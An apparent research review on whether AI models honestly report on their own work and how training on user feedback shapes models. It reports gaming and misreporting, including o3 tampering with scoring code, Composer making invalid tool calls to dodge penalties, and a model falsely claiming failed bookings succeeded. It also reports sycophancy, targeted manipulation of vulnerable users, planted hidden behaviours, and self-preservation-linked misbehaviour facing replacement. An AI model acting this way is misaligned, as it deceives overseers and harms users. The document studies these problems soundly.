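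Wu's best counterexample is an experiment in which the model had to write lines with a set number of words. It learned to trick a weak grader into accepting lines of the wrong length. Among answers with the wrong number of words, the grader rejected about half at first and fewer as training went on, while the share that the model confessed to a different grader rose to 100%.

This experiment lacked a comparison in which the model learned the same trick without confession training. Wu expected that the model's confessions would have been much less accurate in that case, while Barak expected their accuracy to stay flat. Marks leaned towards expecting an improvement, because a model that learns a trick may also become better at recognising it. If confessions improve just as much without confession training, that training doesn't explain the result.

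If they don't improve, the training helped, but perhaps only by making the model check more carefully. To tell whether the training increased honesty, researchers would also need to start with a model that knowingly hides its misconduct when asked. They could then train it to confess on unrelated tasks and test whether it stops hiding the misconduct. Marks suggested another comparison, with the confession given as an ordinary reply to a user's question, to test whether the special format makes a difference.

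Marks has the stronger case on the existing evidence. Wu argues that trying harder to find the truth is close to being honest. The difference may not matter for most performance reviews, since a developer benefits from a more complete list of faults either way, but it does matter when a model has something to gain from leaving a fault out.

### A reporter that switches on after the work

Split Personality Training deals with part of the shared-weights problem by putting the reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model does the task. The developer then switches it on, asks for a review of the answer, and removes the review from the conversation. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does the task.

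Dietz and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of reward models and to deny doing so. One invented preference was for answers that mention the populations of countries, whether relevant or not. Half of the answers under review exploited these preferences.

| Reviewer | Answers with the behaviour detected | Clean answers passed | Overall accuracy |
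|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| The original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96% |

The original Llama had no training as a reviewer, so the gap between 72% and 96% may partly reflect better reviewing rather than inside knowledge. A fairer test would give the original model the same adapter training. But the written reviews often named the invented preferences, which weren't in the adapter's training data. A version trained without anything related to reward hacking also reached 96%.

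The reporter was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless it was specifically trained to. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to report. An automated attacker could also get the reporter to approve harmful answers, after about four attempts on average.

The separation works in only one direction, because the adapter relies on the underlying model and further training of that model could change what the reporter detects or discloses. The concealment training came before the adapter, so the experiment doesn't test what happens if a model keeps training under pressure to hide things from its reporter.

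In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) use an adapter to get a model to report what it learned from fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower set of data. They compare the model's internal activity on that data with its activity on ordinary requests. They then train the adapter to keep the difference active while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything about its responses is unusual. Another part of the training gets the model to describe the behaviour in plain English instead of acting it out.

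In one experiment, researchers planted seven hidden behaviours in versions of Qwen3-14B, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but not to others. Adapters trained with a new method produced some correct reports for all seven. An earlier method, which trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones, ranged from always right to always wrong, and when it failed it described behaviours the models did not have. The new method produced about half as many false reports.

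The method needs the fine-tuning data and a new adapter for each model. It reports learned tendencies, so a developer could use it to check whether training on an agent's own grades had taught the agent something unwanted, but not to review the agent's work on a particular task.

### False confessions and real lies

A detailed confession isn't necessarily true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no planted fault that still gave a specific, sinister-sounding account of its goals. It also found that confession rates varied greatly with the planted behaviour and the wording of the question. Wang and colleagues met a similar problem with the model that hid its ability at mathematics. When they had it write the user's next message, it called wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also called 40% of correct solutions wrong.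 Tests of confession training therefore need to include good work as well as bad.

A model that researchers have trained to say something false may not believe the opposite. Cooney, Africa and Irving report in *Did you lie?* that many existing test models lack that belief, which makes earlier results hard to interpret, whether positive or negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their mathematics model, although it could often recognise its own false statements. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* does not train models to lie, but studies Qwen3 models that already often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts.

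Training on known lies may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On new kinds of cases, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors.

### When admissions have consequences

Most of these experiments don't punish the model for what it admits. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B and then trained the models not to reveal them. The models confessed less often, even on questions that the training hadn't included. A developer who deducts marks for admitted faults may accidentally create the same pressure to hide them.

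*hacktrace* (2026) tested penalties for cheating in code generation, comparing those based on a model's self-reports with those from a separate detector. On problems where no honest solution could pass the visible tests, a cheating solution still earned a reward of 0.66 after a mild self-report penalty, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Cheating also earned more than failing under the detector's penalty.

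In another comparison, the self-report penalty also took an average of 0.75 points off honest solutions that passed, because the reports increasingly scored them as cheating. The detector's scores for honest solutions stayed near zero. With a much heavier penalty, 1.2% of solutions involved cheating when the penalty was based on self-reports, compared with 0.3% when it was based on the detector.

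Penalties based on a lie detector have a related weakness, since a model can avoid them by learning to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that these penalties reduced deception only when the detector caught a high share of lies and the training both kept the model close to its starting point and used answers collected beforehand instead of new ones from the model in training.

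Even when training rewards honesty, a model may learn to be honest only when it expects a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave models related to OpenAI's o3 different beliefs about whether their grader valued honesty or finishing the task. An early version behaved much the same under both beliefs. A later version broke its promises far less often when it believed the grader valued honesty (9% of cases). Confession requests that resemble those used in training may have the same effect, so developers also need to test models with questions that don't suggest anyone is grading the reply for honesty.

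## Deployed systems that ask their users

When a model reports on its own work, the developer has to worry about whether the report is honest. A deployed product can ask its users instead, and a popular product has millions. But users can't see everything the system did, and most never respond.

### The self-feeding chatbot

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built an early loop of this kind around a chatbot for small talk. The chatbot didn't compose its replies. It ranked replies that people had written and used the one at the top. The loop had five steps:

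1. The researchers train the chatbot on conversations between people. They also train a classifier to estimate how satisfied a user is.
2. During a conversation, the classifier reads the user's latest message. "What are you talking about?" is a bad sign.
3. If estimated satisfaction is above 0.5, the conversation continues, and the system saves the user's message as an example of what a person would say at that point.
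4. If it is lower, the chatbot asks, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The system saves the answer as feedback, and the chatbot asks for a new topic.
5. The researchers periodically retrain the chatbot on everything collected.

The training data included up to 131,438 examples from conversations between people, and training the classifier took only 1,000 rated examples. Deployment added 60,000 user messages and 60,000 pieces of feedback. The test was to pick the reply a person had actually given from 20 candidates, so random guessing would score 5%.

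| Training data | Starting with 20,000 human examples | Starting with all 131,438 |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| With user messages | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| With feedback | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| With both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

The loop added 9.4 points when human examples were scarce and 1.6 when they were plentiful. Feedback was the more valuable of the two additions, with 20,000 pieces helping on average about as much as 60,000 ordinary messages, even though nearly half the feedback couldn't have been used word for word as a reply. Some pieces were instructions, such as telling the model to answer the question about having children.

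The researchers tried training the chatbot on those of its own replies that the classifier had rated as satisfactory. With the smaller starting set, this lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%.

The user's reaction was also a much better guide to mistakes than the chatbot's uncertainty. The classifier caught 84% of the bad replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were bad. A rule based on uncertainty caught only 4% when the researchers required at least half of the replies it flagged to be bad. The classifier has an advantage in this comparison because it uses what the user said after the mistake, but that extra information is also the reason to involve users.

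The users were paid workers told to chat, and unpaid users might ignore the question or leave. The researchers didn't filter out the workers' poor answers, so the data was at least realistically messy. A bigger limitation is that accuracy measured how well the chatbot predicted what another paid worker had said, not whether anyone enjoyed the conversation more. The researchers also retrained on feedback only once while collecting it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after many rounds.

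### From reactions to rewards

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that interrupting users to ask what went wrong can annoy them. Many products therefore ask for less, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply. A short survey at the end of a session covers the whole task but doesn't identify the step that failed. Products can also record implicit signals, such as whether the user accepts a suggestion, rephrases the request or comes back the next day.

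Developers can use these signals to compare versions of a model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. They can also turn the signals into rewards for training. Because few users react, this often requires a second model that predicts how the others would have reacted.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta used the hearts that users can add to replies from the company's chatbot as a training signal. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

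| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The version trained with the large reward repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and took on a more cheerful tone, but the length of their replies barely changed. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the reward did not favour accuracy.

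Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people return, since people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. The increase from the small reward is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

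### New versions every few hours

Cursor, the maker of coding software, retrains on live use much more often than most developers. Its Tab model suggests edits as a programmer types and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

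0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Feedback must be on the current version's suggestions, because the training method estimates how to improve the model that made them. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users made as many requests as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain in acceptance rate came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Users were interrupted less, but these figures don't show that the model wrote better code.

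Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Replies also arrived 10.3% faster, which alone could have reduced dissatisfaction.

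Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid penalties in training. Cursor at first discarded attempts containing an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the editing rate had fallen sharply.

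Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide in live use, because real users want their work done, and that each attempt at it becomes a bug report. This is plausible for an agent that stops editing, but less so for faults that users don't notice, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works.

### The steps of one published loop

Developers can also use people's ratings without touching the weights. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* is a worked example for outside developers. Although OpenAI calls the process retraining, it changes only the agent's prompt:

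1. An agent summarises about 70 sections of a regulatory document for an injectable drug.
2. Reviewers rate each summary as good or bad and add comments, such as a request for bullet points. A model judge can replace them.
3. The system writes a new prompt from this feedback, and the agent produces new summaries.
4. Four graders score the summaries. One looks for the section's chemical names, another checks that the length is near 100 words, a third measures similarity to the original text, and a model judge assesses accuracy and completeness.
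5. If the combined score passes a threshold, such as 0.8, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise the system tries again, up to a limit of perhaps ten attempts, and then alerts an engineer.

In the manual version, people also rate the new summaries, and one suggested stopping point is when more than 80% receive positive feedback. The automated version leaves users out and uses the model judge. OpenAI notes that its platform doesn't yet let a program retrieve users' ratings.

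Two of the graders also show how a fixed check can misjudge a summary. A 150-word summary scores 0.7 for length and fails that check, however good it is. The chemical-name check accepts a summary that includes every name but misstates what the substances do. The model judge might catch that error, but a developer who relies on the combined score should still have an expert read some of the summaries that pass.

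### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

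The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can make training encourage flattery. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 0.2 and raises the reward from ratings by 0.5. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05, but if they have a weight of 0.5, it raises the total by 0.05.

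OpenAI's explanation is credible, but the company called it an early assessment and gave no results from training the same model without the ratings, so we don't know how much of the flattery the ratings caused. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so their use alone doesn't explain the flattery.

Several checks failed to stop the release:

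- OpenAI's automated evaluations of behaviour and ability generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test's measures included the same kind of thumbs ratings that the company had used in training, so the test wasn't an independent check. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, even sincerely, flattery raises both the training reward and the test result.

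The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a release over problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. In the first post, it blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That might reduce flattery that people tire of, but it wouldn't help if the flattery keeps them coming back.

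User feedback was also part of the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days, so user reports can be useful even when training on user approval is harmful.

### Learning whom to manipulate

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice quickly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a case that would be harder to detect, in which a model mistreats only the users who reward it for it.

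They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model towards conversations with especially positive feedback and away from those with especially negative feedback. They then collected new conversations with the updated model. It learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

- When users wanted support for drug use or violence, it encouraged them.
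- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded. The users couldn't see the error and gave good feedback.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the dangers. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation well.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

The researchers then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and still gave the others appropriate advice. Descriptions of the users' personalities helped it tell the two groups apart, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

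An average rating would hide a large change among a small group of users. If approval among the vulnerable 2% of users rose from 40% to 90% while everyone else's stayed at 70%, overall approval would rise by 1 point, and the developer would see only a small improvement.

The remedies worked unevenly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy-like conversations, though it made the models look safer on standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

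No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. They also describe the set-up for advice about harmful acts as unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that a simple training method can produce a model that finds and exploits a small vulnerable group, but it can't show how often this happens in products. It also shows that a developer has to examine conversations with different kinds of users, because overall averages and standard tests can look fine.

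### When feedback helps and when it is noise

Even sincere feedback can be hard to use. Liu and colleagues studied public logs of chatbot conversations and found that messages late in a conversation often contained complaints, corrections or rephrased requests, while praise was rare. Praise was also an unreliable sign of quality, since it tended to follow slightly more toxic requests. Some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request, apparently to encourage it to continue.

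The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the requests that had drawn complaints, working either with the complaint or from the original request alone. They then trained two smaller models on these answers. In one comparison, using the complaints raised Vicuna-7B's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, the same training lowered its score from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users leave unstated may make a model worse at following explicit instructions.

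Part of the noise may come from using a language model to pick the feedback out of the logs. In a set of conversations that people had labelled in full, the model found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give a more favourable account in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had models revise faulty answers with and without feedback. In some tests they planted the fault themselves, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts so that it deletes every account. In others they used complaints from real conversations.

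| Faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Model judges often missed the benefit of feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash fixed a planted fault only when given feedback, a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. For real complaints, the figure was 34%. Liu and colleagues also used model judges, so they may have underestimated the value of feedback.

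The evidence from planted faults is stronger than the evidence from real complaints. Another model judged whether each revision had fixed the fault, and its verdicts agreed well with human labels for planted faults (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). The judge may therefore have been right more often on real complaints than the 34% suggests.

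Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the judges likely failed because they and the model both lacked information that a user can supply. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

Not every complaint is suitable for training. A model classified only 48% of the real complaints as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given good feedback on that recipe, but training on it may lead the model to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them.

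### Why approval rises

Approval can rise because the system does better work, because its manner is more pleasing, or because different users are answering. Ratings from a live product can't separate these explanations, and more than one may be true.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of chat models on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, refined partly with data from real users. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight newly deployed models increased engagement, with one measure of its depth rising by up to 19.4%. People may use a chatbot more because they enjoy it more or because they find it harder to stop. Instruction following also rose from 59.2% to 84.8% over the project, so the models improved at something besides holding attention, but this doesn't show why engagement increased.

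Because so few users rate replies, a small change in who does can greatly affect the approval rate. Suppose a model gives 80,000 good replies and 20,000 bad ones. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good replies and a thumbs-down to 3% of the bad ones, so 800 of the 1,400 ratings are positive, or 57%. An update then makes the tone warmer, and users give a thumbs-up to 1.5% of the good replies. Now 1,200 of the 1,800 ratings are positive, or 67%, although the model makes as many mistakes as before. Approval would also rise if the most dissatisfied users stopped using the product, because they would no longer leave ratings.

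*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can undermine people's control over their own beliefs and actions, includes an analysis of rated conversations with Claude. It acknowledges that people who choose to leave ratings may differ from other users, and that an apparent trend over time may partly reflect a change in when people leave ratings.

An A/B test removes some of these doubts. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so a difference between them probably comes from the model. But it doesn't control which users press the feedback button, or whether they are rewarding accuracy or charm. Developers can reduce the first problem by surveying a random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply. To separate quality from manner, they also need to check outcomes for both versions.

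This matters more because Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit, and Cursor can release a retrained version a few hours later. Someone who requested the Open Library repair might approve the one-line patch on sight and discover a week later that the identifier is still missing. By then, the approval could have influenced dozens of new versions.

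## Case reports: developers who question their models

A few organisations have published accounts of asking a model about its own work or treatment, or of reviewing an agent as they would an employee. These accounts can show that the practice exists and that someone acted on an answer, but not that the system improved as a result. The model's answer could be checked against outside evidence in only some of these cases.

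### Right when asked, wrong when acting

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, ran OpenAI's o3 on software and research tasks and found that it sometimes cheated. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring system first calculated the correct answer, then compared the program's output with it. o3's program searched the scoring system for that answer and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to finish almost instantly.

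METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that after o3 had produced one plan to cheat, researchers asked it, "Does the above plan or action adhere to the user's intention in this task?" It answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

All ten answers concerned the same plan, so they show that o3 gave this answer consistently, but not how often it admits to cheating. METR gives no overall rate. On many tasks o3 seemed aware that it was cheating, but on some it reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted.

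METR could judge these answers because people had reviewed the runs. It looked for suspiciously high scores in one set of tasks and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the runs in another. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people checked the flagged runs. Both also missed cases. When METR tried the two methods on the same runs by an older Claude model, both found the same two real examples, the model reading the runs found two more, and the search for high scores found one more.

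Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. On one task, agents often wrote code to read the answers to a set of programming problems, wrongly assuming that they had access to those answers. METR counted this as reward hacking even though there were no answers to find, but it acknowledges that the case is unclear. If a model defended such a plan, it would be hard to call its self-report false.

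METR doesn't describe using o3's answer to change the model's behavior. It excludes successful cheating from the scores it reports, but based on its own review. Another of its tests suggests that giving the answer back to o3 as a note would have done little. The researchers added an instruction to one task, such as to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. These instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. An instruction not to cheat contains much the same information as o3's own "no", and o3 evidently had that information already.

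A model's answer about how it did may be more useful to the people who maintain the tests. METR suggests that when a monitor catches cheating, developers could fix the loophole in the scoring code instead of punishing the model. A model's admission could also lead them to the loophole. The research on trained confessions gives another reason not to punish the model.

### Interviews before retirement

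Anthropic has acted on answers its models gave in retirement interviews, though no test could confirm them. In November 2025, it promised to interview its models when it retires them and to keep the records along with the models' weights. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons for taking care over retirement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had misbehaved when it faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. Some users valued particular models. Anthropic also thought models might have preferences that matter morally, though it called this the most speculative reason.

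The interviewers ask about the model's development, use and deployment, and they take particular care to record any preferences about future models. Anthropic did not promise to act on these preferences.

Anthropic first tried the process with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model was broadly neutral about its retirement but made several requests, including a standard process for the interviews and more support for users who had come to value a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a trial support page for those users. In both cases, the answer led to changes in the company's practices rather than in a model's behavior.

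Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic told the model about its deployment and how users had responded to it. When the interviewers asked about its preferences, it said it was interested in sharing its thoughts and creative work outside conversations with users. They suggested a blog, and it agreed. Anthropic planned to publish weekly essays by the model for at least three months. Staff would read each essay first and could veto it, but would not edit it.

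Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to paying users and, on request, to developers. It attributes this decision to the model's character and its appeal to users and researchers, so this isn't clear evidence that Anthropic acted on an interview. The essays are better evidence, although the interviewers proposed the specific idea, and a sycophantic model might have agreed to whatever they proposed.

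Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview, the model's confidence that the interview is genuine, and its trust in the company can all bias its answers. The interviewers also choose which facts about the model's deployment to share with it. A model that has just been told how much users liked it may answer differently from one that has been told about its failures.

These answers are preferences, so they need a different check from assessments of performance. Researchers can compare a model's claim that it answered most medical questions correctly with the right answers, but no answer key exists for a wish to write essays. They could instead test whether the wish is stable by asking in new conversations, changing the wording and varying the suggestion. If the model agreed just as readily to a proposal that it publish nothing, its agreement to a blog would be weak evidence that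 it wanted one. Anthropic doesn't describe any such test in either announcement. Even a stable preference wouldn't show that the model has experiences, or that satisfying the preference matters to it.

Anthropic argues that while the moral status of models is uncertain, it is worthwhile to document their preferences and grant requests that are easy to meet. This argument doesn't require the models' answers to be accurate. But a developer who wants to learn what a model does badly needs accurate answers, and the experiments on self-knowledge give little reason to expect a model being retired to know its own weaknesses.

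### An index with Claude as the rater

Anthropic has also used Claude to assess how much of the company's work Claude does. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level below full autonomy, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while people oversee it. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

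A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic produced the ratings:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
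4. A separate Claude judge assigned the level of automation.

IT之家 describes only one safeguard on the ratings, which is to separate the investigator from the judge. The judge may catch a careless conclusion, but two copies of Claude could share the same idea of what it means to lead a task. If the investigator overlooks an hour that a researcher spent correcting the plan, the judge can't take it into account. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

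A fairly small error rate could change the headline figure a lot. Suppose, ignoring any weighting of tasks, that Claude really leads 15% of them. If the judge recognises 95% of those and wrongly promotes 14% of the others, the reported share is

0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.14 ≈ 0.26.

If the judge had made as many mistakes in February, it would have reported at least 14% even if Claude had led no tasks, so February's figure of under 1% is somewhat reassuring. But mistakes are most likely on tasks that fall just short of counting as led by Claude, and there were probably more of these by August. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the change better than the exact level.

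In a study of how people use its coding agent, Anthropic also checked Claude's labels against outside evidence. A model read each session and classified the kind of work, and Anthropic compared these labels with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed changes. This check can confirm that code changed, but not that the change was good.

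Anthropic's January 2026 report on Claude's economic effects comes closer to a performance review. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude about anonymised records of its conversations, including how successful it had been. Anthropic also tested the accuracy of the resulting measures and described the tests in the full report.

For the research index, Anthropic could compare the ratings with records of how often people intervened between the first request and the finished result. It could also have staff rate a random sample of tasks, but they should do so before seeing Claude's rating, because people tend to follow an AI's lead. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), professional analysts worked with a coding agent that had been randomly assigned an option to favour, and they chose that option 86% of the time.

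Staff opinion is a limited check even without that influence. Anthropic used a staff survey in an earlier report on the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In its own research, METR had also found it difficult to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

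### An outside assessment of the same company

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI.

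This makes it more plausible that Claude contributes a great deal to the company's research, but it doesn't confirm the 26%, because METR estimated how fast the models improve and the index measures who does the work. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up progress if those tasks mattered little, and it could speed up progress considerably even if people led every task.

METR also collected self-ratings, through informal Slack polls and interviews, from employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model. On average, they reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This doesn't contradict the 1.9 figure, which is for the pace of model improvement rather than individual productivity. But the 12 comes from people's impressions of their own work, and METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason to treat it cautiously.

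Other researchers can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The assessment is still more independent than a rating by Claude, because METR saw the underlying data and formed its own view.

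Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic separately plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. They could then re-rate a sample of the tasks behind the index.

### A weekly review of a sales agent

Some companies have people regularly review their AI agents' work, much as they would review a colleague's. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here’s How to Give One* describes the practice at Asymbl, a company that organises work between people and AI agents. Salesforce sells the software Asymbl used to build its sales agent, so it has an interest in presenting the practice as a success, and the article is better evidence of what Asymbl does than of how well the practice works.

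The agent, which staff call Teddy, reads emails from potential customers, judges whether they suit the company, directs them to the right part of the business and tries to arrange a meeting with a salesperson. Every week, human sales staff review its emails line by line, checking tone, empathy and whether it passes people to a human when it should. Since it handles more than a thousand potential customers a week, they may read only a sample, but Salesforce doesn't specify.

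When an agent misses a goal, a manager studies the session to work out what went wrong and what the agent should have done, then changes the script that governs how the agent reasons and acts. The assessment comes from the people reviewing the emails, so the loop depends on their judgement of what makes a good sales email rather than on the agent's self-knowledge. Their judgement might differ from what persuades a customer.

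Asymbl also reviews an agent that answers employees' questions about matters such as benefits and bereavement. Asymbl asks whether the agent gave the right answer and whether its tone, clarity and judgement suited the situation. Separating the two questions is sensible because a kind answer can still misstate someone's leave entitlement.

A third agent coordinates about 50 others to produce a weekly briefing for the chief executive. It once delivered a briefing without gathering new data. Asymbl responded by having people and other agents check the data, analysis and page styling before the briefing reaches him. A check that new data has arrived can be an outcome check, and it would catch the same omission even if the agent learned nothing from the review.

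Salesforce also explains why Asymbl doesn't leave the assessment to ordinary users. Nancy Xu, who manages Salesforce's AI products, points out that people use an agent to get their work done, not to teach it. An expert may also know things that users couldn't convey with a thumbs-down, for example that an agent should confirm before transferring one kind of customer to a person but transfer another kind immediately.

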